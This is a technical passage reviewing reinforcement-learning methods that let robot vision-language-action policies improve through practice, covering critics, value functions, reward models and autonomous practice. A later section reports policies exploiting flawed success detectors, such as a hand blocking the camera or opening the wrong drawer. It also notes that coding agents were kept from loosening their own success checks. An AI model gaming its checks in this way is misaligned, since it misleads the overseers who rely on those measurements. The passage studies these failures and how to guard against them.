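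where *x* is the token plus the robot's readings, $a_{1:C}$ is the actor's chunk of *C* actions, $\tilde a_{1:C}$ is the VLA's proposal, and $Q_\psi$ is a small critic trained much like the one in HIL-SERL, but on whole chunks. The first term favours chunks that the critic rates highly, and the second penalises departures from the VLA's proposal. The number β sets the balance between them. When Xu and colleagues removed the second term, performance fell more than with any other change they tried, because the actor then had to search the full range of possible movements. The opposite danger is that the actor merely copies the VLA. To prevent this, they blank out the proposal in half of the training samples.

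RLT trains the robot on only the most delicate part of each task, which usually lasts 5 to 20 seconds. Training took 400 to 1,000 episodes, or 15 minutes to five hours of robot data. According to Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the 15 minutes of Ethernet data took two hours to collect, including resets and other overhead.

On the screw task, RLT raised success from 20% to 65%. On the Ethernet and charger tasks, the VLA was already fairly reliable, and RLT mainly improved speed, completing the delicate phase about three times as fast. The median Ethernet insertion took 66 control steps, or 1.3 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds for human operators and 4.6 for the VLA alone. Half of the final policy's attempts were faster than every human demonstration. The VLA tended to approach the port, retreat and try again. The trained robot pushed the plug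 straight in, and if the plug caught, it kept pressing and wiggled it, a technique that appeared in none of the demonstrations. Finding new behaviour like this is the benefit of reinforcement learning, but it also means that engineers can no longer learn everything the robot might do from the demonstrations.

The faster policy wasn't necessarily more reliable. On the Ethernet task, a version of DAgger trained on the same takeovers had a similar success rate but was slower. The 65% success rate on the screw task still means that about one attempt in three fails.

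### Practising only the steps that fail

RLT has one practice phase per task, which an operator starts by hand. Longer jobs may have several weak points. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, start from the observation that the whole task succeeds only if every step does. If the robot completes step *i* with probability $p_i$ from the states it usually reaches, then

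$$\Pr[\text{success}] \approx \prod_i p_i$$

If three steps of a task each succeed 98% of the time and a fourth succeeds 50% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 47% of the time. Perfecting the three good steps would raise that only to 50%, while raising the weak step to 95% would bring it to 89%. Practising the entire task wastes robot time on steps that already work, and if the reward comes only at the end, the robot gets no reward for doing one step better when a later step fails.

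Their method, PARTS, gives each weak step its own reward and its own small "residual" policy, which adds a correction to the frozen VLA's action. Leaving out a final check on the command, the robot executes

$$a_t = \bar a_t + B_k \odot M_k \odot u_t$$

Here $\bar a_t$ is the VLA's action, and $u_t$ is the correction, with each entry between −1 and 1. The mask $M_k$ is 1 for the parts of the movement that weak step *k* may change and 0 for the rest. $B_k$ sets the largest change allowed, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. For instance, when the robot sorted LEGO bricks smaller than those in its demonstrations, it often failed to close the gripper far enough. In one version that Su and colleagues describe, the residual policy could change only how far the gripper opened, and the VLA controlled everything else. An attempt counted as a success if the brick rose at least five centimetres and stayed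 in the gripper for a second.

After 17 minutes of practice, the share of bricks sorted within the time limit rose from 54% to 82%. Practicing for 29 minutes at unplugging a cable from one router and plugging it into another raised success from 10 in 20 to 19 in 20. Success on the hardest task, putting two earbuds into their charging case, quadrupled. Su and colleagues report that the LEGO and earbud tasks together averaged 32% before training and 61% after, which suggests that earbud success rose from about 10% to 40%.

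Su and colleagues also gave rival methods the same amount of robot time, without human corrections. On the cable task, RLT succeeded in 14 of 20 trials, compared with 19 for their own method. The gap suggests their method is better, but it could be chance with so few trials, and they had to rebuild RLT from its description because no official code existed. A method that kept updating the VLA fell to 4 in 20, worse than with no practice, and sometimes failed at the unplugging step that had worked before. This supports freezing the large policy so that practice on a weak step can't damage the others.

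PARTS needs no takeovers during practice. AI coding agents write the programs that decide when a correction applies, whether an attempt succeeded and how to reset the scene. People still have to find the weak steps, specify what each correction may change, and review the programs' decisions. On the earbud task, a person also checked the success labels, because a seated earbud looks almost the same as one resting on the case. The person also intervened when the robot couldn't pull an earbud back out.

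### What happens when the workspace changes

All three methods teach one skill at a time in a prepared workspace, with someone nearby. Human involvement has shrunk in some respects but remains common. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a later method tested on five tasks with a different arm, still starts each task with 20 demonstrations and relies on human corrections.

A near-perfect score in these tests is weak evidence of how well the robot would perform in a different workspace, because the trials vary only what the training varied. Ten thousand successful insertions under one lamp would give a precise estimate of the failure rate under that lamp, but not under another. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not randomise conditions extensively or test their method in unstructured environments. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises human-in-the-loop methods of this kind for not explicitly addressing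 visual robustness.

Moving the whole motherboard shouldn't matter if the gripper starts at the same distance from the slot, because HIL-SERL measures the gripper's position relative to where it started. The robot also inserted the card while someone moved the board, although Luo and colleagues present this as an illustration without a success rate. A board of another colour or a stiffer slot could cause errors in both the policy and the success classifier, since both learned from images of the original scene. A policy can also find states that such a classifier wrongly labels as successes, as Luo and colleagues noted in their work on SERL.

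There is evidence that even mild changes reduce success. Xu and colleagues scored the screw and zip-tie skills both from prepared starting positions and as part of the full task, where the robot had to pick up the objects itself. Success was lower in the full task because errors from the earlier steps carried over. Su and colleagues had a similar problem with the earbuds. To save time, they restarted practice from nearly the same position after each attempt, and the corrections could become so specialised to that position that they failed in the positions that arose during the full task. Retraining on recorded attempts, with more weight on the successful ones, reduced the problem.

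HIL-SERL failed when Xu and colleagues tried it on the Ethernet task. They attribute the failure to a control rate of 50 actions a second, compared with 10 in the original experiments, and to having no boundary on the robot's movements. Charles Xu and Sergey Levine worked on both projects, so this was not a hostile replication. The 100% scores evidently depended on the engineering around the learning method as well as the method itself.

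The practical answer is to retrain the robot when something changes. Luo and colleagues suggest using the method in factories that make many products in small batches, where a few hours of supervised practice could be reasonable. But HIL-SERL starts from scratch each time, so total training time grows with every skill, and its 12 skills took almost 24 hours. A packing robot that meets new cartons and products every week would need a way to reuse what it learned from earlier ones.

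The speed of these methods is encouraging for the optimists' argument. Once engineers know which step fails, a robot can often improve it substantially within a day, but this takes hundreds of attempts. The memory-card policy used 32,000 recorded actions in episodes of at most 100 actions each, which means at least 320 attempts. That is acceptable when a failure means a crooked card and the controller limits the force. If a failure could injure someone, engineers would need a harmless way to reproduce it before the robot could practise.

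## Training a large policy on its own deployment record

RLT and PARTS freeze the large policy and train a small network beside it. What the robot learns stays in that network and covers only the steps that engineers picked for practice. RECAP, the method behind Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6 model, instead retrains the whole VLA on the record of its own attempts. The name stands for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". Amin and colleagues released it as a preprint in November 2025 and presented a revised version at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026.

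RECAP works in rounds. The robots attempt a task, in some episodes with an operator standing by to take over, and people mark each episode as a success or a failure. The learner trains a value function on everything recorded so far, uses it to label each action as better or worse, and retrains the policy on the actions and their labels. Every round, this retraining starts from the original pretrained model, which Amin and colleagues found useful for avoiding drift. Su and colleagues had seen a VLA lose skills under continued updates.

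### Predicting how much time is left

The value function in the earlier packing example estimated the probability of success. RECAP's value function also takes time into account, because its reward charges the robot for every step:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t=T \text{ and the episode succeeds} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t=T \text{ and the episode fails} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

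*T* is the last step and $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. The rewards still to come add up to minus the number of steps left in a successful episode, and to a large negative number in a failed one. A value close to zero therefore means the robot has almost finished, and a very low value means it is slow or likely to fail. Assembling a box takes much longer than folding a T-shirt, so the learner divides the values by each task's maximum episode length, which puts them all between −1 and 0.

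The value function divides this range into 201 bins and outputs a probability for each. During training it receives the camera images and instruction from one moment of a recorded episode, together with the total reward that actually followed, and learns to put a high probability on the matching bin. If the longest episode lasts 200 seconds, each bin covers about one second. The estimate is the average over the bins:

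$$V(o_t,\ell) = \sum_b p_\phi(b \mid o_t,\ell)\,v(b)$$

where ℓ is the instruction, $p_\phi$ is the predicted probability of bin *b*, and *v*(*b*) is the value that the bin stands for.

The advantage then follows from the formula given in the first section. Suppose the value function predicts 40 seconds to go when the packing robot reaches for a carton, and 25 seconds to go once 10 seconds have passed. Counting in seconds, the robot collected a reward of −10 in between, so

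$$A = -10 + (-25) - (-40) = 5$$

The robot did in 10 seconds what the value function predicted would take 15, so its movements have an advantage of 5 seconds. If it had fumbled and the second prediction had been 38 seconds, the advantage would have been −8 seconds. In practice the differences are smaller, because during task training Amin and colleagues look only 50 steps ahead, about one second of movement.

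### Asking the policy for its better behaviour

The learner labels each action positive or negative by comparing its advantage with a threshold. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the actions in the robot's own rollouts count as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they reduced the share to about 10% because the starting policy already succeeded reliably but slowly, and they wanted it to copy its fastest movements.

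The learner adds the label to the policy's input as text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", just before the actions. It then trains the policy to reproduce the recorded action given the images, the instruction and the label. This is ordinary imitation learning with one more input. During deployment, the system always supplies the positive label. The value function isn't needed then, so the method doesn't slow the robot down.

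In theory, the new policy has the form

$$\hat\pi(a \mid o,\ell) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o,\ell)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I,o,\ell)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o,\ell)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the average behaviour in the record, *I* stands for a positive label, and β controls how strongly the label counts. With β = 1, the right-hand side reduces to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I,o,\ell)$, which is what the policy outputs when it receives the positive label.

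For example, suppose the robot approached the carton from above in 20 of 100 recorded attempts and from the side in the other 80. If 60% of the approaches from above were labelled positive but only 10% of those from the side, the record contains 12 positive approaches from above and 8 from the side. Given the positive label, the policy will approach from above 60% of the time instead of 20%. Setting β to 2 would raise this to 90%. This requires the policy to learn the average behaviour too, so the learner leaves out the label in 30% of the training samples. Amin and colleagues use β = 1 by default and warn that high values can produce overly aggressive motions.

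A policy of this form performs at least as well as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, provided the advantages are right. It may still be worse than the latest policy, because $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ averages over all the people and policies that produced the record. Relabelling also can't reveal a good approach that isn't in the record. RECAP relies on randomness in the policy and on human takeovers for new behaviour, which Amin and colleagues call a relatively naive way to explore.

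### What happens to takeovers and failures

Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function estimates. The rest of the episode gets its labels in the usual way. This assumes the operator is always right, but Amin and colleagues concede that operators can't guarantee the best behaviour and that taking over can be disruptive.

RECAP addresses late takeovers, which Sirius and HABC handled only partly. When the packing robot wedges an item on a carton flap, the predicted time to completion should jump well before the operator reacts, so the movement that caused the wedging gets a negative label.

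RECAP also keeps failed episodes in its training data. In one recorded failure, a robot opens a refrigerator door and then tips over the water filter it was supposed to take out. Filtered imitation, which copies only successful episodes, discards the whole episode, including the well-executed door opening. RECAP can label the opening positive and the tipping negative. The episode also helps train the value function to recognize when a task is going wrong.

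The benefit of training the *policy* on bad actions is less obvious, because with β = 1 and unlimited data, a policy given the positive label should behave exactly like one trained on the positive actions alone. But robot data is limited, and both labels train the same network. Amin and colleagues argue that models generalise best when they train on a lot of data, so it makes sense to keep the bad actions and mark them as bad.

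The more usual way to improve a policy with reinforcement learning is a policy gradient method, which directly raises the probability of actions with a high advantage. This requires calculating the policy's probability for a given action. π\*0.6 generates its movements by flow matching, which starts with random numbers and refines them over several steps into an action chunk, and there is no practical formula for the exact probability of that chunk. PPO, the best-known policy gradient method, also works best with fresh data from the current policy, but running new robot episodes after every few updates is impractical. RECAP avoids both problems because it trains the policy only to imitate recorded actions.

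### Laundry, boxes and espresso

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a robot with two fixed arms and three cameras. For each task, they first fine-tuned the pretrained model on demonstrations, with every label set to positive. The resulting SFT policy collected the first round of practice data and is the main baseline. Human raters judged whether each episode succeeded within the time limit. Throughput is the number of successful episodes per hour.

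| Task | Time limit | Practice data | Change from the SFT policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | Two rounds of 300 autonomous episodes | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% after one round |
| Fold diverse laundry, scored on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 autonomous episodes, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | One round: 414 autonomous episodes, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
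| Assemble, label and stack a box in a factory | 600 s | Two rounds, each with 600 autonomous episodes and 360 with corrections | Throughput fell in round one, then about doubled in round two |

The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the diverse laundry. Much of the gain in throughput must come from speed, because a robot that goes from 80% to 90% success at the same pace completes only an eighth more tasks per hour, even though it fails half as often. Speed matters to a business, but it doesn't reduce the number of failures that someone has to clear up. On box assembly, most of the remaining failures were timeouts, which probably did no harm beyond leaving the task unfinished.

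In the box experiment, the robot assembled boxes more reliably after the first round of practice but completed fewer per hour. A customer who received that update would not have seen a gain in output until the next one.

To find out how much the labels contribute, Amin and colleagues trained two other methods on the same T-shirt data. PPO performed poorly, and they could keep it stable only by allowing very small changes to the policy. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates all recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a high advantage, reached a reasonable success rate but produced a much slower policy. RECAP had the highest throughput of the three, even though the other two had a slight edge because the data came from RECAP's own policies and included their later, better attempts. RECAP did worse when it trained only on demonstrations and corrections, without the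 autonomous episodes. These comparisons cover one fairly easy task, and Amin and colleagues say the relative usefulness of corrections and autonomous practice depends on the task.

In a separate experiment, Amin and colleagues targeted one mistake. The SFT policy often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down if the shirt started out flat on the table in a certain position. They started every episode from that position and counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and faced up. After two rounds of 600 episodes each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues credit autonomous practice alone, but the preprint's appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous episodes and 658 with operator corrections, which may also have helped.

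This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to fix failures through training. As with the memory card, though, it took many harmless attempts, here more than a thousand, and engineers had already identified the failure.

### The 13-hour espresso run

π\*0.6 also made espresso drinks for 13 hours without a break, according to the paper. The company's own account puts the run between 5:30 in the morning and 11:30 at night, which would be 18 hours. In other long runs, the robot folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home and assembled 59 boxes for packaging chocolates in a factory.

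These runs show that the system can keep working for hours, which short trials can't establish. But they had no baseline or fixed scoring protocol, so they are weak evidence of how much RECAP improved the robot. They are also too short to rule out a failure rate that would matter to a business, since even 59 boxes without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of one in 20.

### A specialist for every task

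Amin and colleagues train separate policies for making espresso and assembling boxes. Each specialist starts from the same pretrained model but goes through its own practice rounds, so what one learns doesn't carry over to the other. They also test each specialist in the setting where it practised. Physical Intelligence's general models have been improving as well. The company publishes a statement from an order-packing partner that noticed a clear improvement with each generation up to π0.6, but that model doesn't include RECAP.

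Each round of retraining takes about 200 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, ranging from 20 to 520 hours. A round could take less than a day if spread over many chips. Human work is harder to reduce, because people still judge the outcomes, reset the scenes and provide corrections.

### Values learned from a mixed record

After a round or two, the record contains demonstrations, human corrections, and rollouts from both old and new policies. RECAP's value function learns from the outcomes of all these episodes, so it predicts how an episode usually turns out when this mixture of people and policies is in control. But the goal is to improve one particular policy, and the predictions may be inaccurate for that policy alone.

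Suppose the packing robot has wedged an item 100 times, and in 80 of those cases an operator freed it and the order went out. The value function learns that a wedged item usually leads to a slightly late success. If the current policy could free the item alone only 20% of the time, this estimate is far too optimistic, and the movement that wedges the item appears to cause only a minor delay. The estimate can also be too pessimistic. If the newest policy has learned a reliable way to free the item, but the record consists mostly of failed attempts by older policies, the value function will underrate the situations from which the new policy can recover.

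Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their value function describes a mixture and that a critic trained on the robot's own estimates of the future could do better, but they chose their version because it was simple and highly reliable.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ALOE*, offer an alternative, which they tested on robots from the company AgiBot. ALOE stands for "action-level off-policy evaluation". It trains a critic much like the one in HIL-SERL, but for a VLA of about three billion parameters and for whole action chunks. Leaving aside the end of an episode, the critic's training target is

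$$y_t = \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^h\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_\theta}\left[Q(s_{t+h},a')\right]$$

where *h* is the length of the chunk, γ is the discount factor, and *a′* is the next chunk that the *current* policy $\pi_\theta$ would choose. The rewards come from the record, but the estimate of the future doesn't depend on who took over afterwards. After the robot wedges the item, the record shows an operator lifting it free. The target ignores the lift and uses the critic's rating of what the current policy would do in that position. If the policy would press down, and the critic has learned from other episodes that pressing down leads to failure, then the wedging movement gets a low rating.

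This approach is more fragile than RECAP's. The critic learns partly from its own estimates, so its errors can compound, and it must often estimate the value of actions that rarely appear in the record. Yang and colleagues reduce this risk by training two or more estimates in parallel and using the lowest. Working with chunks also helps, because credit for the final success passes back through fewer updates. In an episode of 2,000 steps, it takes 2,000 updates to reach the start if each update spans one step, but only 40 if each spans a chunk of 50.

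The policy then imitates the recorded chunks, giving more weight to those the critic rates above what the current policy would typically do in the same situation. This is close to the AWR update that Amin and colleagues found too slow, but the advantages come from a different source.

### How much the new critic helps

Yang and colleagues compared ALOE with AWR and with a version of DAgger that imitates only successful data. All the methods started from π0.5 fine-tuned on 50 to 150 demonstrations per task. The team tested each final policy in 60 trials.

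| Task | Start | DAgger | AWR | RECAP | ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack a phone in a close-fitting container | 5% | 43% | 65% | – | 80% |
| Fold laundry | 15% | 43% | 52% | – | 59% |
| Empty two bins onto a conveyor | 5% | 82% | 80% | – | 87% |
| Place four phone accessories | 10% | 55% | 80% | 70% | 95% |

ALOE came first every time, but with 60 trials, differences of five to seven points, as on the laundry and the bins, could easily be chance. The evidence is better for the two phone tasks, where success depends on precise placement. On the accessories task, failures fell from 30% with RECAP to 5% with ALOE after three rounds of practice. The share of recorded frames in which a person was in control fell from 81% to 6%.

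The RECAP score comes from a reconstruction by Yang and colleagues, which lacked the large pretraining run with advantage labels and marked only the top 10% of the robot's actions as positive. Their AWR policy outscored this version of RECAP by a margin small enough to be chance, while Amin and colleagues found the opposite order. The result is a reason for caution about value functions of this kind, but it doesn't establish that ALOE would beat π\*0.6 on the espresso or box tasks.

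An ablation on the laundry task tests the objection more directly. Yang and colleagues hid the actions from the critic, and success fell from 59% to 50%. When they also replaced the critic's estimates with the returns in the record, as RECAP does, success fell to 45%. Both drops fit their argument, but the last version is nearly the same as the AWR baseline, which scored 52% in the main comparison. A seven-point difference between such similar methods suggests that these figures are noisy.

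The critic's lead was also smaller in ranking situations than in predicting returns. Yang and colleagues compared predictions with the returns that the current policy achieved, and the correlation was 0.96 for ALOE and 0.76 for the value function learned from the mixed record. When they compared only the order of situations, the figures were 0.93 and 0.91. The mixed value function evidently ranks situations well, but it may be weaker at judging individual actions, since in one recording it gave a high advantage to a gripper that had closed on nothing.

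A cautious critic made a larger difference on unfamiliar objects. The robot sorted objects of new shapes and colours successfully 70% of the time when the learner used the lower of two estimates, and 45% when it used their average. In a separate comparison on new objects, AWR succeeded 39% of the time and DAgger 63%, although they had performed about equally on familiar ones. A value function that misjudges new situations can apparently be worse than having none.

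### A single price for every failure

Yang and colleagues count an attempt as a failure if the robot leaves the task unfinished, but also if it hits the table while folding laundry, strikes a bin or damages a phone. The operator ends the attempt when unsafe behaviour seems imminent, and the recording up to that point counts as a failure. This discourages the movement that alarmed the operator, which a reward based only on finishing the task would not do.

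The penalty is the same, however, whether the gripper closes on nothing or the arm hits a bin. Yang and colleagues set it to the average length of an episode. RECAP also uses one penalty for every failure, and both methods penalize each step the robot takes. Suppose RECAP's penalty for a failure equals the penalty for 200 seconds of delay. A movement that saves one second then raises the expected return as long as it adds less than half a percentage point to the risk of failure. That is reasonable if the worst outcome is a crumpled shirt. If the robot could hit someone's hand, the developers would need a much larger penalty for that failure and recorded examples from which the value function could learn to predict it.

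## Practice without a human operator

RECAP and ALOE train a policy on its own attempts, but people still put the objects back after each attempt, judge whether it succeeded, decide what the robot should try next, and stop the arm when it is about to hit something. If each attempt takes one minute of a person's time, a thousand attempts take almost 17 hours. A robot can practise alone only if a machine takes over all four jobs.

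Resetting the scene is often the hardest part of practice without a human operator. Before a packing robot can repeat an attempt, it has to open the carton it just closed and take the item out. The item may also have fallen on the floor. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that restoring scattered objects can be harder than the task itself. A robot that could reset any scene would already have much of the skill it was supposed to learn.

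Picking objects from a bin largely avoids this problem, because the robot can drop each object back in and try again. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) trained a critic on more than 580,000 grasp attempts by real robots. The system produced its own training labels (self-supervision), and the resulting policy grasped unfamiliar objects 96% of the time. The robot kept adjusting its grasp as new camera images came in, instead of choosing a grasp point once and reaching for it.

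*MT-Opt* (2021) extended this approach to many tasks at once. Several robots collected data simultaneously, each on a randomly selected task. A success detector, a neural network trained on video examples of the desired outcomes, graded the final image of each episode. It gave a 0 or a 1 for every task, so a failed attempt at one task could still count as a success at another. But a grade at the end of an episode doesn't show how close a failed attempt came to succeeding or where it went wrong.

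### Rewards that measure progress

In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) built a reward that measures progress throughout the attempt. They trained a three-billion-parameter vision-language model on demonstrations to imitate the demonstrators' actions and to predict how many steps were left until the demonstrator reached the goal. The second objective required no manual labeling, because the recording shows how many steps were left.

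Let $d_t$ be the average number of steps that the model, looking at the camera images from time *t*, predicts are left until the goal. The reward for an action is the fall in that number:

$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1}$$

If the model predicts 30 steps to go before a movement and 28 after it, the movement gets a reward of 2. If the object slips and the prediction jumps from 28 to 40, the reward is −12. The same prediction is used to detect success, and the episode ends as a success when the predicted number of steps remaining, $d_t$, falls to a very small threshold. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this much more reliable than training the model to output yes or no for success.

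During practice, a frozen copy of the model computes the rewards while another copy controls the robot and learns. Each action's return is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with each further step weighted 10% less than the one before. Training makes actions with a high return more likely. After each set of updates, the learner discards the data and the robots collect more with the new policy.

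The reward has a useful side effect, which appears when one rewrites it with $V_t = -d_t$, the value of the situation at time *t* if the *demonstrators* took over from there:

$$r_t = (1-\gamma)\,V_{t+1} + \big[\gamma V_{t+1} - V_t\big]$$

The part in square brackets speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. The rest favours situations from which the demonstrators would finish quickly, so the robot stays close to what they knew how to do. However, the model has little basis for scoring failures that no demonstrator encountered. Ghasemipour and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that the success rate can fall if training continues after it peaks.

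They tested the method on real robot arms that push blocks around a table. The success rate rose from about 62% to about 88% after roughly 20 hours of practice on three or four stations. This practice added only 3% to the number of recorded episodes, whereas quadrupling the number of demonstrations had made almost no difference to success. In another test, the team replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which was absent from the model's robot data. A banana pushed in the wrong place spins instead of moving forward. After eight hours of practice on two stations, the robots had learned to push it at the middle or the tips, and the success rate rose from 63% to 85%.

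One person looked after all the stations. They gave no success labels, but reset a station when a block fell off the table or when nobody had shuffled the blocks for a few minutes. This needs far less labor than one operator per robot, though an 88% success rate still means about one failure in eight.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward model that would also work on unfamiliar tasks and robots. Their model, VLAC, compares two images and estimates how much closer the second is to completing the task. Its training label for frames *i* and *i* + Δ*t* of a demonstration with *T* frames is

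$$c = \frac{\Delta t}{T-i}$$

For example, from frame 40 to frame 55 of a 100-frame demonstration, the robot covers 15 of the remaining 60 frames, so the label is 25%. Reversing the two images gives a negative label. The labels don't require recorded robot actions, so Zhai and colleagues could train on more than 3,000 hours of video of people as well as about 1,200 hours of robot data. They sometimes paired a video with the wrong task description and set the label to zero so that the model would learn to check the task description. VLAC also gives a separate signal when it judges the task complete.

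On four tasks, including scooping rice and unfolding a mat, VLAC's rewards helped a policy improve from about 30% success to about 90% within 200 episodes. However, each final score comes from only ten trials, and nine successes in ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 56%. The policy had also started from nearly 100 demonstrations per task. Zhai and colleagues found training unstable, because a policy that went too long without a success could deteriorate beyond recovery. To prevent this, they added demonstrations and picked starting positions by hand, both of which require a human operator.

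### What a wrong detector teaches

Suppose a success detector recognises every real success but also marks 5% of failures as successes. If the packing robot succeeds 20% of the time, 100 attempts produce 20 real successes and 4 false ones, so one rewarded attempt in six is a failure. At 98% success, 100 attempts produce an average of 0.1 false successes, or about one in every 980 rewarded attempts.

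Random errors of this kind slow learning down but don't misdirect it. If *p* is the true success rate, the average reward is

$$p + 0.05(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.95p$$

which still rises whenever the robot gets better. The trouble is that detectors tend to make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose all four false successes are orders with a torn shipping label, which the camera can't see. Tearing the label earns the full reward, so practice can eliminate the other 76 failures and leave these four untouched. The robot then succeeds 96% of the time while the detector reports 100%. At the start the detector passed 5% of failures, and now it passes all of them, because those are the only failures left. Likewise, if a policy succeeds 98% of the time, both of the failures remaining in every hundred attempts may be ones the detector can't recognise.

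Rejecting real successes becomes a more important error as a policy improves. If a detector wrongly accepts 5% of failures and wrongly rejects 5% of successes, then at a 98% success rate it rejects 4.9 successful attempts in every 100 and only 1.9 failed ones. An engineer looking for faults in the rejected attempts would find that 72% of them were fine. HIL-SERL's classifiers, which are generally more than 95% accurate, may make errors at a similar rate.

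Robots do exploit errors in how their success is judged. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases, describes one from 2017 in which a person watched a screen to judge whether a robot hand was holding an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Automated judges have the same weakness. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained to assemble a nut using scores from a vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

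That failure is easy to spot by checking the true success rate. *CriticHack* (2026) documents a subtler one. Using a learned visual reward to train a policy to open a drawer raised task success by 10.2 percentage points, but the policy also acted on the wrong object more often. The same thing happened with a second reward model and in an experiment on a physical robot.

Training can make a robot act on the wrong object more often because it replaces low-scoring attempts with anything that scores higher. Suppose the reward model gives 0.9 for opening the right drawer, 0.6 for opening the wrong one and 0.1 for doing nothing. This ranking is correct, but a robot that often does nothing can improve its score by opening either drawer. The proposed fix is to edit the recorded images so that every object the instruction doesn't mention is back in its original place, then score the attempt again.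 An attempt that moved only the wrong object then appears to have achieved nothing. This removed the effect in all the reported tests, including those on the physical robot. Without such a check, developers who watch only the success rate would see it improve and miss that wrong-object failures were becoming more common.

### Coding agents that run the experiments

Someone still has to build the resets and success checks for each task. PARTS used coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, to build them for individual weak steps. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a project by Nvidia and two American universities, also had such agents carry out most of the research process.

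The agents first write the success check, the reset routine and the safety limits, and people assess the results. For each success check, a person records a few minutes of successes and failures and specifies how accurate and fast the check must be. For a zip tie, an agent wrote a program that uses two camera views to confirm that the strap passes through the head, because one view could be misleading. For inserting pins into a box, the check combines the camera image with the depth of the pin and the force on the gripper.

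After this stage, the agents can use the checks but not change them. That matters because their goal is to maximise the measured success rate, and the easiest way to do so would be to loosen the checks. The agents then read research papers, change the training code, run experiments on the robots and study the recordings. Each of the eight stations has its own two-armed robot and agent, and the agents share code through a repository.

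The robots run unattended, so the safety limits have to work without an operator. A robot that leaves its permitted range of positions and movements fails the attempt immediately, and the reset routine takes over. The gripper also has a maximum force, so if it pushes a part against the wrong spot, it stalls instead of breaking something. Limits like these protect the equipment, but they would not detect a person's hand inside the permitted range.

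Xiao and colleagues report a 99% success rate on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting a zip tie. But an attempt counts as a success if the robot completes the task within eight tries. If each try succeeded independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-(1-q)^8$$

which reaches 99% when *q* is only about 44%. The tries aren't actually independent, since the robot sees the result of each before it makes the next, and Xiao and colleagues argue that this kind of recovery is valuable in real use. They are right where a failed try does no harm. A robot can try a pin again, but it can't untear a label.

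On the pin task, the agents also had to reach 50 successes in a row. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time has about an 8% chance of passing this test, so an agent that tests many versions may eventually pass by luck. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time to near-perfect success from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes, but the agents' computing use grew faster than the number of robots.

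In another experiment, three coding agents, built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, each wrote a control program for Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. All three solved the task in simulation, two of them reaching 95% within about two hours, but two of the three failed on real hardware. Xiao and colleagues blame friction, the robot's own dynamics and the movement of the objects, all of which vary between trials and machines.

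### Choosing the next task instead of resetting

Fang, Li and colleagues avoid most resets by letting the robot continue from wherever the last attempt ended. Their system, FIND, has eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging a mug on a stand and taking it off. After opening the drawer, the robot can practise closing it.

Before each attempt, a vision-language model looks at the table and determines which tasks are possible. FIND then favours the tasks at which the robot has recently done badly. If $\hat p_i$ is the success rate on task *i* over its last 20 attempts, the task gets the weight

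$$w_i = \max(\epsilon,\, 1-\hat p_i)$$

where ε is a small minimum that keeps even mastered tasks in rotation, so that the system notices if the robot gets worse at them. The chance of choosing a task is its weight divided by the total weight of all the tasks that are currently possible. With recent success rates of 90%, 60% and 50%, for example, three possible tasks would have chances of 10%, 40% and 50%.

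The vision-language model compares images from before and after the attempt to classify it as a success or failure. That result is the reward for training a small policy that corrects a frozen VLA, much as in PARTS. The robot executes a correction only when the critic predicts that it will work better than the VLA's own action.

Average success across the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. This figure is more reliable than most in this field because people judged the final attempts independently, with 20 trials per task in each of five training runs. The automated judge's figure was 70.4%, so there is no sign that the policies learned to exploit its errors on a large scale. In an earlier test, the judge had agreed with people on all 100 image pairs, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%. But two images can't show what happened between them, so an attempt with a dangerous movement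 that an operator might have noticed still earns full reward if the drawer ends up closed.

In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, a person had to rearrange the scene 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven it had pushed objects together so that it couldn't separate them, and in two an object was out of reach. Fang, Li and colleagues explain that the VLA's training data hardly covered these situations. The robot therefore gets the least practice in the situations where it needs it most, because a person rearranges the scene.

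FIND looks for weaknesses only among tasks that its developers have listed and the VLA can already do some of the time. It also depends on each task leaving the table ready for the next one. Packing orders fits this requirement less well, since a robot can take an item back out of an open carton but can't easily reuse a carton it has taped shut.

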